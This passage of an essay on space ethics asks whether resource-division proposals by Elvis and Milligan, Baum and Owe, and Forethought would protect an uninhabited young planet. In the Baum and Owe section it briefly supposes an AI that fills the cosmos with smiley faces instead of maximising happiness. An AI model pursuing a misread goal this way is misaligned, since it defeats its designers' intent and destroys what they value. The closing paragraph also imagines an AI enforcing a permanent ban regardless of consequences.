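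Elvis and Milligan mainly want to spare future humans a crisis over resources, and their limit doesn't require anyone to use barren places first. An AI that applied it elsewhere could include Planet C in the eighth it was allowed to use. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* reports that they would allow trade-offs, such as letting settlers who needed more of Mars protect more of the asteroid belt in exchange. That might be fair to people who want wilderness, but it would be a bad exchange for any life that might otherwise have arisen on Mars, since asteroids have almost no chance of producing life.

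Baum and Owe propose a far larger division, the Earth–Cosmos Binary, in which humans would preserve the Earth and its surroundings for existing kinds of life and use advanced technology to rearrange the rest of the reachable cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. Because the cosmos is so large, they think both sides could get nearly everything they want. Even if the preserve included the whole Milky Way, there could still be vastly more matter outside it. The preserve would also be a hedge against mistakes. If an AI that was supposed to maximise happiness filled the cosmos with smiley faces instead, the Earth would still have its value, provided the AI stayed out of the preserve.

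In the basic version, nothing protects Planet C if it lies outside the boundary. Baum and Owe also describe a version with "exopreserves" around inhabited worlds and other places of special moral importance. Planet C is uninhabited, so it would qualify only if the people drawing the boundaries decided its future was important enough. Baum and Owe think it would clearly be good to turn dead planets into places like the Earth, but Planet C will become such a place by itself.

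Forethought's proposals are meant to delay decisions that would be hard to reverse. A country or company that seized the solar system's resources could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance. Forethought suggests banning the use of certain kinds or amounts of resources, or requiring international approval to use them. These rules could be designed to take effect only if AI progress speeds up enormously or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system.

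These rules would protect young planets only incidentally, by keeping everyone away from them for a while. Forethought also recommends that major new laws expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years or after a certain amount of computation. This makes sense while nobody knows how people should use space, but a law protecting Planet C for the 200 million years until life began would need ten million 20-year renewals. If each renewal had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the law would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting that long. A permanent ban enforced by an AI might last long enough, but the AI would have to keep enforcing it even if it discovered that the planet's animals would live in agony.
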